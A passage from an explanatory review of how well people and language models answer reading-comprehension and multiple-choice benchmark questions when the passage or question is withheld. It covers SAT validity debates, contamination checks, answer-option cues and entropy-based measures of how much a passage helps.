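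Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other kinds of function word from both the questions and the passages in BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o fell from 81.5% to 74.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 82.6% to 77.0%. The two models kept 91% and 93% of their scores, close to the average of 89.2% that BERT kept with content words only. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell further, from 77.4% to 60.9%.

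With only nouns, verbs and numbers left, GPT-4o scored 35.7% and Sonnet 38.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. These scores do not show that the passages had become unreadable, because Adeyemi and colleagues count any reply without a recognisable answer as wrong, and a model may fail to identify the stripped-down question as yes/no. Damaging only the passage, as in the BioASQ test, avoids this problem.

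## People who answer reading tests without the passage

Education researchers gave people reading questions without the passage long before anyone tried this on a neural network. In 1964 one researcher published a study of whether students could pick the correct answers before reading, and by 1974 another had checked five major reading tests for what he called passage dependency. In the 1990s the method led to a dispute among psychologists about the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and what correct answers given without the passage prove about a test.

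### The SAT without its passages

*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments in which 197 college students answered well above chance without the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better. Questions that were hard without the passage also tended to be hard in the real exam, as measured by equated delta, the exam's difficulty statistic. Katz and colleagues concluded that scores depend substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

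SAT reading questions had five options, so random guessing would average 20%. The Roanoke Times' *Reading Part/Guessers May Do OK on SAT Test* (1991) reports that Katz's students got 38% on the SAT then in use and 43% on a revised version planned for 1994. FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, gives 36% and 43% in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) for a study that Katz and Lautenschlager published in 1994. The students were in college and probably had larger vocabularies than the high school students the exam is written for, so these scores may be somewhat high.

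Lawrence Hecht, a senior scientist at the College Board, which owns the SAT, told the newspaper that he was not surprised. In his view, reading comprehension includes working out meaning from the wording of the questions and answers. This is reasonable, since someone who cannot read well will not score well from the questions alone. But under such a broad definition, no score without the passage, however high, could be evidence of a flaw in a reading test.

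### What makes a question hard

The best-known defence of the SAT came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the exam. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, Freedle and Kostin (1994) used item difficulty to examine whether such tests are construct-valid, meaning that they measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Earlier researchers had found that features of the question, such as how plausible the wrong options are, predicted its difficulty better than features of the text. As Sorrells and Britton (1997) explain in *An Improved Measure of Reading Skill*, Freedle and Kostin added variables describing the overlap between a question and its text, such as whether an answer option shares words with the passage. With these variables included, eight predictors were statistically significant, and seven of them involved the text.

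Freedle and Kostin reasoned that if students ignored the passages, features of the passages could not make questions easier or harder. They also argued that although Katz and colleagues had shown that many questions can be answered without the passage, students who have the passage during a real exam are unlikely to work that way.

The second point is sound, but the regression is less convincing. According to Katz and Lautenschlager's reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), Freedle and Kostin started with 65 variables, 46 describing the passage and 19 the question. Eight variables drawn at random would include between five and six passage variables on average, so seven out of eight is not striking. Freedle and Kostin also reported that passage variables sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while question variables explained little. But their stepwise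 method adds whichever variables fit best, which gives the larger group more chances to fit by luck.

How much they could explain also depended on the type of question. In an earlier report, *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages*, their variables accounted for 46–59% of the variation in difficulty among 110 main-idea questions, but only 21–29% across 285 questions of all three types. Most of the variation across the full set was therefore unexplained, and could come from the question, the passage or both.

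Passages on abstract subjects tend to produce questions with abstract wording, which may be harder whether or not the student has the passage. A passage feature could therefore predict difficulty even among students who never saw the passage. Running the same regression on the scores of students without passages would test for this. If the passage variables predicted difficulty just as well for those students, they would be weak evidence that anyone uses the passage.

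### What the correlation can show

Katz and Lautenschlager based their argument mainly on the high correlation between performance with the passages and performance without them. The correlation matters because colleges use the SAT to rank applicants. If removing the passages leaves students in nearly the same order, the passages add little to the ranking, even if they raise everyone's score.

A correlation between students' scores with and without the passages doesn't show that they ignore the passages when they have them. Suppose three students score 30%, 40% and 50% without the passages, and 60%, 75% and 90% with them. The correlation is perfect, yet the passages raised the scores by 30 to 40 points. The correlation could come from anything that helps in both conditions, such as a large vocabulary, which helps a student understand a passage and also see which option fits a question. Correlations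 across questions have the same limit, because a question with rare words in its options is harder with or without the passage.

Katz and Lautenschlager also made an argument about individual questions. They reasoned that without the passage, the wrong options should have been at least as attractive as the right one, but Sorrells and Britton report that students preferred the correct option on more than 60% of the items. If "preferred" means that the correct option was the most popular of the five, that would happen by chance on about 20% of items, so 60% is clear evidence that the options contain clues to the answer. It does not mean that 60% of the items can be solved without the passage, because an option can be the most popular even if only 30% of students choose it and the other 70% get the item wrong.

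A study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999), found much the same. Students took reading tasks from two parallel forms with and without the passages. Without the passages, students did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their verbal SAT scores. The item analysis classed more than 60% of the items as flawed, though the same caution applies if "flawed" rests on a similar comparison of options. The study's conclusion that performance is "primarily" associated with factors unrelated to reading the passage goes further than these results, since the correlation with verbal scores would also appear if good readers were good at working out what a missing text was about.

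Freedle and Kostin had suggested a more direct test: checking whether students who score well also come away with a coherent picture of the text. Sorrells and Britton did something close to this with 347 Air Force recruits, who read 16 passages, half from the SAT and half from a military entrance test. The recruits answered the usual multiple-choice questions and also took a test of how the concepts in each passage relate to one another, which the researchers scored against the answers of two experts per passage. The two tests measured very similar things, which favours Freedle and Kostin. However, both were also about equally good at predicting the recruits' scores on general knowledge tests. Someone who already knows the subject can relate its concepts correctly without learning much from the passage, so prior knowledge could account for part of the agreement between the two tests.

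(The experts themselves answered only 82.9% of the SAT questions correctly with the passages available, against 93.8% of the military ones. Some SAT questions were evidently hard, or debatable, even for people who knew the field.)

### How students worked out the answers

Neither side's statistics show how students answer questions without the passage. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993), Donald Powers and Susan Wilson of ETS gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions of the kind planned for the 1994 exam, without the passages, and then asked about their strategies in a questionnaire.

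Students most often reported choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions and reconstructing the main theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers in the set. These two strategies were also more likely to lead to the correct answer than any others on the questionnaire. Powers and Wilson regard them as closer than the alternatives to the ability the test is meant to measure. That is reasonable, since working out what a text must have been about is a form of inference from written language, though it is not comprehension of the passage. The evidence also comes from what students said afterwards, and people do not always know how they arrived at an answer. Powers and Wilson-Leung (1995) published the work as a journal article, *Answering the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions without the Passages*. Powers (1995) reanalysed the data in *Performance by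 Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task* and found that male and female students had used similar strategies with similar success.

Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that Powers and Wilson compared 350 high school juniors, who answered without the passages, with 10,000 other students who had taken the new test with its passages in a trial. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the students with passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some items. If 21 points was the largest difference on any item, the passages helped surprisingly little. But the juniors had been chosen from among verbally able students, and if the trial group was more mixed, the comparison understates how much the passages help. Half of the juniors thought that skipping the passages might help when time was short, though most recommended reading them.

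Katz and colleagues had already tested whether students pool information from several questions. In a 1991 study, which FairTest summarises, they shuffled the questions to separate those on the same passage. Students who got the shuffled questions did not score significantly lower than those who got the normal order, and both groups beat chance. Katz and colleagues suggested that the students relied on test-taking skills, or on cultural knowledge they shared with the question writers.

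Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing question sets of different sizes. The more questions students had about the same missing passage, the larger the share they guessed correctly. The correlation between a question's difficulty with the passage and its difficulty without it also rose. Freedle and Kostin's explanation is that students search for thematic coherence, trying to work out what holds the material together even when they have only a list of questions about a passage. If they are right, the correlation that Katz and colleagues took as a sign of a bad test comes partly from a skill that good readers use anyway.

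The two results conflict less than they seem to. Students who get the questions in random order may still recognise which ones belong together and combine them, whereas students who get fewer questions have less to combine. A statistically non-significant difference may also be real but too small for the study to detect. So pooling probably raises the scores, but the ETS results do not show that it explains all of the advantage over chance. The current SAT removes most of the opportunity to pool. Each short passage now comes with a single question, as the College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* describes.

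### The Nelson–Denny test

General knowledge plays a larger part in the Nelson–Denny Reading Test, which psychologists use to diagnose reading disorders in adults. Each of its two forms has seven passages, taken from high school and college textbooks, and 38 questions with five options each. In 2010 Coleman and colleagues gave one form or the other, without the passages, to 253 college students, who answered 44–47% of the questions correctly. Another 26 students, considered at risk of a learning disability or attention disorder, scored 41%.

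Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) gave 115 undergraduates both forms of the Nelson–Denny test without the passages, and measured their intelligence and reading skills, in *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*. The students averaged 16.4 correct answers on one form and 17.0 on the other, when guessing would give about eight. Those whose verbal comprehension was in roughly the top tenth of the population got 18 or 19 right, and those at or below the population average got 13 or 14. Verbal comprehension and reading skill each predicted the score separately. Among the verbal subtests, vocabulary and general information were most consistently related to the score.

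Differences between subjects also suggest that students use what they already know. They answered 54–55% of the questions on science passages correctly, but only 29–32% of those on humanities passages. Ready and colleagues suggest that science courses may be more alike than humanities courses, so more students have met the same material. A passage about a particular novel or painter is harder to anticipate.

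Half of the questions are literal, about details stated in the passage, and half are interpretive, requiring the reader to draw conclusions from it. On one form, students without the passage got 51% of the interpretive questions right and 37% of the literal ones. On the other form, there was no significant difference between the two kinds. A question that seems to require deeper reading can be easier to guess, perhaps because a sensible conclusion stands out among the options in a way that a date or a name does not.

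The organization that runs the American law school entrance exam has used Nelson–Denny scores to decide who gets extra time. Without the passages, students with a diagnosed learning disability scored about as well as other students. Ready and colleagues therefore worry that a bright student with a reading disorder could score too high to be identified. They did not give these students the test with its passages, so they could not check whether good guessers get inflated scores.

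Ready and colleagues describe a 2006 study of the Gray Oral Reading Test in which people without the passages beat chance on 56 of 65 items. Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on items that people could answer without the passage, and worse on items that required it. This is stronger evidence of a flaw than the SAT correlations because it uses a diagnosis made outside the test to show that the guessable items fail to separate weak readers from good ones.

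### Comparing people with machines

People have since taken machine benchmarks without the passages too. In *STARC* (2020), they scored 39.5% on RACE, close to BERT's 41.0%, and 32.1% on a newer benchmark, OneStopQA. The last column of the table gives the share of questions people would have to solve to get each score if they guessed at random on the rest.

| Test | Options | Score without passage | Share solved |
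|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 1994 study | 5 | 36% | 20% |
| Revised SAT, 1994 study | 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Nelson–Denny, first form | 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Nelson–Denny, second form | 5 | 45% | 31% |
| RACE | 4 | 39.5% | 19% |
| OneStopQA | 4 | 32.1% | 9% |

Different people took these tests, so small differences in scores mean little. But the SAT was not clearly harder to guess than RACE, even though professional test writers try out SAT questions on thousands of students. A benchmark may therefore have been made carefully even if a question-only baseline beats chance on it.

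A student who answers without the passage is more like a prompted language model than like a baseline trained from scratch, because only the baseline has been trained on thousands of questions from the same test.

Powers and Wilson's students did best when they combined information from different questions about the same passage. Most machine baselines can't do this because they receive one question at a time, but a language model could if it got every question about a passage in a single prompt. Researchers can measure how much this helps by scoring the same model with questions given one by one and in sets. They can detect the use of general knowledge by comparing scores on familiar subjects with scores on obscure or invented ones, and detect badly written options by withholding the question as well as the passage.

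Correlations between scores can be misread in the same way on machine benchmarks. If the language models that score highest with the passages also score highest without them, the reason may only be that larger models both know more and read better. To find out whether a model uses the passage, researchers have to change what the passage says and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

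## Language models that answer without the passage

The question-only models of 2018 learned little from anything except their training questions, so if one of them beat chance, the dataset most likely contained a pattern that predicted the answers. A pretrained language model has also been trained on much of Wikipedia and the web, and it may answer from what it learned there. A high question-only score from such a model therefore does not prove that the dataset contains such a pattern.

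### Knowledge, contamination and cues in the options

A model that picks the right option without the passage may be using general knowledge, as when a question asks what Google is mainly used for. It may also succeed because of contamination, or because only one option is plausible or well phrased.

Changing the test is a more informative check for contamination than the usual method of searching the training data for the benchmark's wording. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that such searches don't detect when a model's broad knowledge, learned from other texts, happens to cover the answers.

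| Explanation | Change to the test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the options | Ask for the answer without giving options | The score drops by more than lost lucky guesses can explain |
| Contamination | Ask about texts written after the model's training | The score drops |
| General knowledge | Ask about invented people and events | The score drops to chance |

These tests overlap because a text written after the model was trained is free of contamination and also contains facts that the model could not have learned from other sources.

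A model's score without the passage also depends on the prompt. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) gives a model an empty passage under two instructions. The first tells it to answer from the passage, which measures how often it answers from memory anyway. The second tells it to use its own knowledge, which measures how much it can answer from memory. A low score under the first instruction does not show that the model lacks the answers, because it may answer from memory only when told to.

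### Reading exams without the passage

In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) at Cambridge trained ELECTRA, a pretrained language model comparable to BERT, on three multiple-choice datasets, with and without the passages. RACE++ adds college exams to RACE, COSMOSQA tests common sense, and ReClor tests logical reasoning at graduate level. All three have four options per question.

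| Input | RACE++ | COSMOSQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 85.0% | 84.5% | 69.8% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| Options only | 41.8% | 57.4% | 49.0% |

On ReClor, adding the question to the options raises the score by less than three points, so nearly all of the score without the passage comes from cues in the options. On RACE++, adding the question raises the score by over 15 points.

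Testing a model on a dataset it was not trained on helps separate knowledge from cues. The options-only model trained on RACE++ scores 21.4% on COSMOSQA, below chance, so the cues it learned do not help there. The RACE++ model that is also given the question scores 54.0%. Liusie and colleagues conclude that the models have a skill that dataset bias cannot fully explain. The COSMOSQA result supports this, although the two datasets could share some pattern linking questions to correct options. On ReClor, the two models score 34.0% and 34.8%, which gives no sign of useful knowledge.

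*Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) includes a test that uses 200 speeches on 50 controversial topics. Systems have to decide whether each speaker is for or against. Knowledge cannot help because both sides are equally common for every topic. The systems scored exactly 50% without the speech, which is chance, and 65.0% with a transcript. On DREAM, a dataset of dialogues with three options per question, the same systems scored 46.1% without the dialogue and 86.0% with it.

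They also showed the full-input system only part of each text. On the reading datasets, accuracy rose roughly in step with the amount shown. On the speeches, accuracy was 64.5% with the first fifth and 52.5% with the last. But the speeches averaged about 1,000 tokens and the researchers had cut them to 512, so the "last fifth" came from around the middle of a typical speech, and its low score is not evidence about how speakers conclude.

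### Two measures for a single question

An average score does not tell an exam writer which questions to fix. Liusie, Raina and Gales therefore proposed two measures for individual questions. Both use entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the answer. If the model gives each option y a probability P(y), the entropy in bits is

H(Y) = –Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

The expected number of options, also called the effective number, converts this into a more intuitive quantity:

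N(Y) = 2^H(Y).

With four options, the score ranges from 1, when the model is certain, to 4, when it has no preference. A well-designed question should score close to 4 without the passage.

Contextual mutual information measures how much the passage C reduces the uncertainty, given the question Q and the options O:

I(Y; C | Q, O) = H(Y | Q, O) – H(Y | Q, O, C).

The first entropy comes from the model trained without passages and the second from the full-input model.

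One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone can rule out David without the passage. Suppose a model gives the other three names a probability of one third each. Its entropy is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the expected number of options is 3. The passage mentions "her sister Emma". If the full-input model gives Emma 97% and each other name 1%, its entropy is 0.24 bits and its expected number of options is 1.18. The mutual information is 1.58 – 0.24 = 1.34 bits, out of a possible 2. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

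Another question asks whom the charity Make-A-Wish helps, and the options are sick children, serious officers, famous actors and popular singers. If the model without the passage assigns "sick children" a probability of 97%, the passage can remove at most 0.24 bits of uncertainty.

Neither measure takes into account whether the model is right. If a model is confident of a wrong answer without the passage and equally confident of the right one with it, the mutual information is zero, even though the model needed the passage. A few questions had negative values, which Liusie and colleagues attribute to the models' imperfections. A perfect model could produce them too, because only the average over passages is guaranteed not to be negative. A single passage can make a reader less certain, for instance by casting doubt on the obvious answer.

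### People on the same questions

Three graduate students answered 100 questions on which the model's predictions had the lowest entropy and 100 on which they had the highest, without the passages. The students averaged 91.7% on the low-entropy questions and 31.7% on the high-entropy ones, while the model scored 99.0% and 24.3%. People can therefore answer the questions on which the model is most confident, so its confidence does not depend on clues that only a machine could use.

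Some of these questions test what a language exam is supposed to test. One asks which word is closest in meaning to "scorched" (the answer is "burned"). A pupil who gets this right without the passage shows knowledge of English vocabulary, though not of the text. The students were also highly educated, and a teenager learning English would probably guess fewer answers correctly.

The students answered the 50 questions with the highest mutual information and the 50 with the lowest, first without the passage and then with it. On the highest 50, the passage improved the students' score by 69.3 points and the model's by 68.0. On the lowest 50, it improved the students' score by 24.7 points and the model's by only 3.3. (These figures come from the results table; the text of the paper gives 71 and 22 points for the students.) Low mutual information can therefore mean that the model didn't benefit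 from a passage that helped people.

### Why the gap is small at level C1

*Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 448 questions from English exams at four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (near-native). The models were trained on RACE++, not on the Cambridge questions. The last column gives the share of questions on which the exam candidates, who had the passage, most often chose the correct answer.

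| Test | Questions | With passage | Without passage | Normalised gap | Candidates' most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 5,642 | 86.8% | 59.4% | 0.56 | – |
| B1 | 115 | 90.4% | 50.4% | 0.39 | 91.3% |
| B2 | 222 | 73.4% | 48.6% | 0.49 | 90.5% |
| C1 | 72 | 56.9% | 51.4% | 0.83 | 90.3% |
| C2 | 39 | 64.1% | 48.7% | 0.61 | 89.7% |

At C1, the passage adds only 5.5 points, or four questions out of 72. The gain is small because the score with the passage is 33.5 points lower at C1 than at B1. The score without the passage is about the same at every level, so C1 questions are no easier to guess than B1 questions. Taken alone, the normalised gap of 0.83 could be misread as showing that the passages are nearly unnecessary.

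The candidates' most popular answer was correct on 90.3% of the C1 questions, so the passages contain the information needed. If the full-input model did as well, the normalised gap would be 0.40, almost the same as at B1. The small gap at C1 therefore comes mainly from a weak full-input model.

That 90.3% comes from a vote among at least 100 candidates per question, so every individual candidate may have scored lower. The average C1 candidate got 61.3% right, not far above the model's 56.9%. Although the model was not especially weak for an exam-taker, it was a poor measure of how much the passages can contribute.

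Liusie and colleagues conclude that the higher exams are harder because they demand more comprehension. The scores without the passage were stable, which supports this conclusion. They also conclude that the Cambridge questions are less open to guessing than RACE++. This second conclusion is less certain, because the model had trained on RACE++ questions and had never seen a Cambridge one. On ReClor, a model trained on RACE++ scored 34.8% without the passage, while one trained on ReClor itself scored 51.8%. Training on Cambridge questions could similarly raise a model's scores on them without the passage.

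### OLMo on benchmarks made from Wikipedia

The Cambridge models had trained on thousands of exam questions. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead prompted four OLMo models with questions alone. OLMo's training data is public and includes Wikipedia, the source of the passages in all six benchmarks they used. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without the passage.

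| Benchmark | OLMo 7B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| AdversarialQA | 2.1 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| BoolQ | 36.4 | 48.7 | 61.4 | 45.9 |
| WikiWhy | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| HotpotQA | 2.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

The models did poorly on SQuAD 1.1 (the original SQuAD), although their training data very likely included earlier versions of the articles. Training on a text is evidently not enough for a small model to recall a particular detail from it. Many SQuAD questions are also unclear on their own, because crowdworkers wrote them with the paragraph in view. The prompt also gave the models the option to reply "unanswerable", which is always wrong on SQuAD 1.1.

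On SQuAD 2.0, replying that a question is unanswerable is correct about half the time. A model that gave this reply to every unanswerable question, and answered 5.8% of the others correctly, would score about 53%. The scores of 52–56% therefore show almost no knowledge of the answers, and the jump of about 50 points from SQuAD 1.1 comes from the scoring rule.

On BoolQ, three of the four models score below the 50% expected from guessing, most likely because they sometimes replied "unanswerable" to a yes/no question. These scores don't show how much each model knew without a count of how often it gave that reply.

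*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) avoids this problem by telling six frontier models to guess even when unsure. Lucky guesses on yes/no and either/or questions would correctly answer about 3% of all its questions about document collections. The models answered more than half of the yes/no and either/or questions correctly, which suggests that some of their correct answers were not luck.

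Wu and colleagues also tested whether memory affects a model's answers when the passage is present. They collected later Wikipedia edits of the passages and compared them with the versions in the training data, after removing the questions that each model could answer without the passage. Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B dropped from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People showed no consistent decline, so the edits had probably not made the questions unanswerable.

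The 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because of the same selection effect as in Sugawara and colleagues' hard subsets. A model that ignored the passage would score zero on the questions that remain. This selection cannot explain the decline, because it applies to both similar and dissimilar passages, so familiarity with a text apparently helps a model answer questions about it.

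### Questions about yesterday's news

Researchers can use fresh text to rule out contamination. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 to write questions about news articles from the previous 24 hours. The version of 22 March 2025 has 2,350 four-option questions. Li and colleagues also tested the models on an open-ended variant.

| Model | Options, no article | Options, with article | Open-ended, no article | Open-ended, with article |
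|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% | 17.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.2% | 96.5% | 17.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 95.7% | 16.1% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 94.8% | 2.7% | 82.9% |

GPT-4o could not have read the articles in training, yet it chose the right option for 60.0% of the questions. If it knew 17.7% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 38%. The other 22 points must come from the options, or from knowledge that lets it recognise an answer but not produce it.

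One question asks which hospital admitted Pope Francis in February 2025. The options are St. Peter's Hospital, Vatican Medical Center, Gemelli Hospital and Apostolic Palace Clinic. A model that knows Gemelli is a large hospital in Rome can choose it without having heard about the Pope's illness. Choosing it this way depends on both general knowledge and weak wrong options, so a test for only one of them would miss part of the explanation.

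The open-ended score may understate how often GPT-4o can answer correctly without the article, because the model has to match a phrase from the article without being able to copy it.

Some of the questions are not about news. One asks what year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). Four doctoral students reviewed a later set of questions, and in about a quarter of their judgements they said a question relied on older information. In a separate test, four students guessed the answers to 100 questions before reading the articles and got 10 right. This is fewer than random guessing would give, apparently because the form let them answer "I do not know".

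### Puzzles with a necessary example missing

Removing the whole passage often makes it obvious that something is missing. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, removed a single piece of information instead. They used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver works out the rules from these examples and then translates new sentences. The solver should need no prior knowledge of the language.

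For each example, Majmudar and Filatova counted the questions containing a word found only in that example, then deleted the example with the highest count. In 46 of the puzzles, this removed a word that at least one question needed. They told the models to reply "N/A" to any question they could not solve from the puzzle.

| Model | All examples | Key example deleted | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
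| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 15.1% |

The models rarely abstained. GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini did so on only two puzzles. But small drops in the averages are expected, because one deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions.

In the Pali puzzle, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and two of the eight questions need it. Gemini scored 88%, or seven correct answers, both with and without that example, so it must have answered at least one of the two correctly without it. One asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle separately supplies the words for king, village and god, so "is" is a natural guess for the remaining verb. The other requires writing *hoti* in Pali, which is much harder without knowing the language.

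Majmudar and Filatova also asked Gemini which of the shortened puzzles could still be solved. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a shortened version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. The evidence for memorisation is weaker than this count suggests. On one of the 21, Gemini scored zero both times. On seven others, it scored higher on the shortened version, which could be chance because each model attempted each version only once.

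The clearest cases are Welsh, Swedish and Estonian, where Gemini answered every question correctly after the targeted deletion. These languages are well represented online, so Gemini may have learned them in training. The puzzles have also been public for years, so its training data may include the solutions. Majmudar and Filatova leave open whether memory, knowledge of languages or inference explains the results. New puzzles in the same languages would help separate memorised solutions from knowledge of the language.

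A model that can answer from memory may still use the text it is given. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean language model, tests models on 836 questions about manufacturing, first without misleading information and then with a document that misstates the answer. Qwen3.5's F1, which here combines correct answers and correct refusals, fell from 67.4 to 7.8, and A.X K2's fell from 69.0 to 41.4. Both models often followed the document instead of answering from memory.

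### Long documents

Benchmarks with long documents are especially prone to this problem because they often use published novels, reports and papers. *LongBench v2* (2024) has 503 four-option questions on documents of at least 8,192 words, and it tested five models with and without the documents. The last three rows give scores from the A.X K2 report for 2026 models.

| Model | With document | Without document | Normalised gap |
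|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 33.1% | 0.32 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3% | 27.6% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4% | 30.0% | 0.35 |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2% | 26.2% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 25.8% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.6% | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8% | – | – |
| A.X K2 | 62.2% | – | – |

The benchmark's makers describe most of the scores models get without the documents as comparable to random guessing. The standard error of guessing on 503 questions is 1.9 points, so that description fits every model except Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o. Even those two scores need careful interpretation, because the correct answer is C for 30% of the questions, and a model that always picked C would match Qwen2.5-72B.

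GPT-4o's results by task are better evidence of knowledge. It scored 40.0% without the document on questions about a single document, which include detective novels and other fiction, and 25.6% on questions about several documents. The benchmark's makers suggest that models had seen some of the texts in training. On structured data such as tables, GLM-4-Plus scored only 6.1% without the document. Random guessing would rarely score so low, so the model probably often gave no valid answer. Such refusals also lower the overall scores without documents.

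No one appears to have published scores without the passage for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 on LongBench v2, either for the whole benchmark or for its 125 questions about several documents. With the texts, GPT-4o scored 44.0% on those 125 questions. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), which uses a method that divides the work among several agents, reports 60.1% for GPT-5.4, 59.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 61.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 67.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

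Progress since 2024 is therefore hard to interpret. If Qwen3.5 still scored 33% without the documents, its normalised gap would be 0.20, and most of its lead over GPT-4o would come from better use of the text. If it scored 45%, the gap would be 0.51, and much of the lead could come from greater background knowledge.

Some researchers now use the no-document test to select questions instead of reporting it as a score. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) keeps only the questions from 12 datasets that a model cannot answer without the text. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from LongBench v2 and a related benchmark without the documents, and discards those it answers correctly. A model guessing at random would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so this screening also discards some questions that do require the document. A model trained on more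 text may also find it easy to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

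## Language models that see only the answer choices

Most multiple-choice benchmarks that developers now use to compare language models have no passage. Their questions test what a model knows or can work out, so the closest equivalent of hiding the passage is hiding the question. The model then sees only the answer choices, like the choices-only baselines that scored 41.8% on RACE++ and 49.0% on ReClor.

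Researchers prompt a model with the lettered options and ask for the correct letter, sometimes after fine-tuning it on many sets of options and their correct answers.

### Four models on three benchmarks

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted four open-weight models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) with only the answer options from three benchmarks. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects such as mathematics and history. In HellaSwag, the model picks the right ending for a short description of an everyday activity. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples that showed the options and the correct answer but not the question. When a reply contained no valid answer letter, the researchers gave it 0.25 points, the expected score for a random guess.

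The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. LLaMA-2 had the largest lead, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 percentage points above the baseline. Larger models tended to score higher, including among three sizes of LLaMA-2.

HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a system may do well by telling human writing from machine writing. To test how much a model can learn from the datasets alone, the researchers also trained T5-Large, an older and smaller language model, on just the answer options. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above the prompted models, but only roughly matched the majority baseline on ARC. HellaSwag's options therefore contain patterns that a model can learn from the dataset. On ARC, the prompted models probably relied on knowledge from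 their earlier training, although a stronger model than T5-Large might have learned patterns from that dataset too.

### Memory, single options and the missing question

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for these scores. To test for memorisation, they kept the question and removed everything that distinguishes the options. One prompt repeated the correct answer four times, another left all four options blank, and a third listed no options. The model had to name the correct letter, which it could do only if it remembered that letter from training. Only one of the scores on these prompts beat the majority baseline, and only barely.

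This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the answer letters. But a model may have been trained on a website that gave a question and its answer without the letters. Such a model would fail all three prompts but might still recognise the right option in a choices-only test.

The second explanation is that some options look right or wrong on their own. A model may have learned that "Albert Einstein" is often a correct answer, or that options containing "not" are often wrong. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They then converted the replies into a score for the whole item:

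- If the model marks k options as true and the correct one is among them, it scores 1/k.
- If it marks only wrong options as true, it scores 0.
- If it marks none as true, it scores 0.25.

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together, so the researchers conclude that cues in single options do not fully explain the results. They left out Falcon, which did very badly on the true/false task. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher with one option at a time, as one would expect if each machine-written ending has a recognisable style.

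However, this scoring rule understates how much a model can infer from each option alone. Suppose a model assigns the correct option a 90% probability of being true and each of the other three 60%. It marks all four as true and scores 0.25, although choosing the option with the highest probability would have given the correct answer. Part of the apparent benefit of comparing options may therefore come from being able to rank them.

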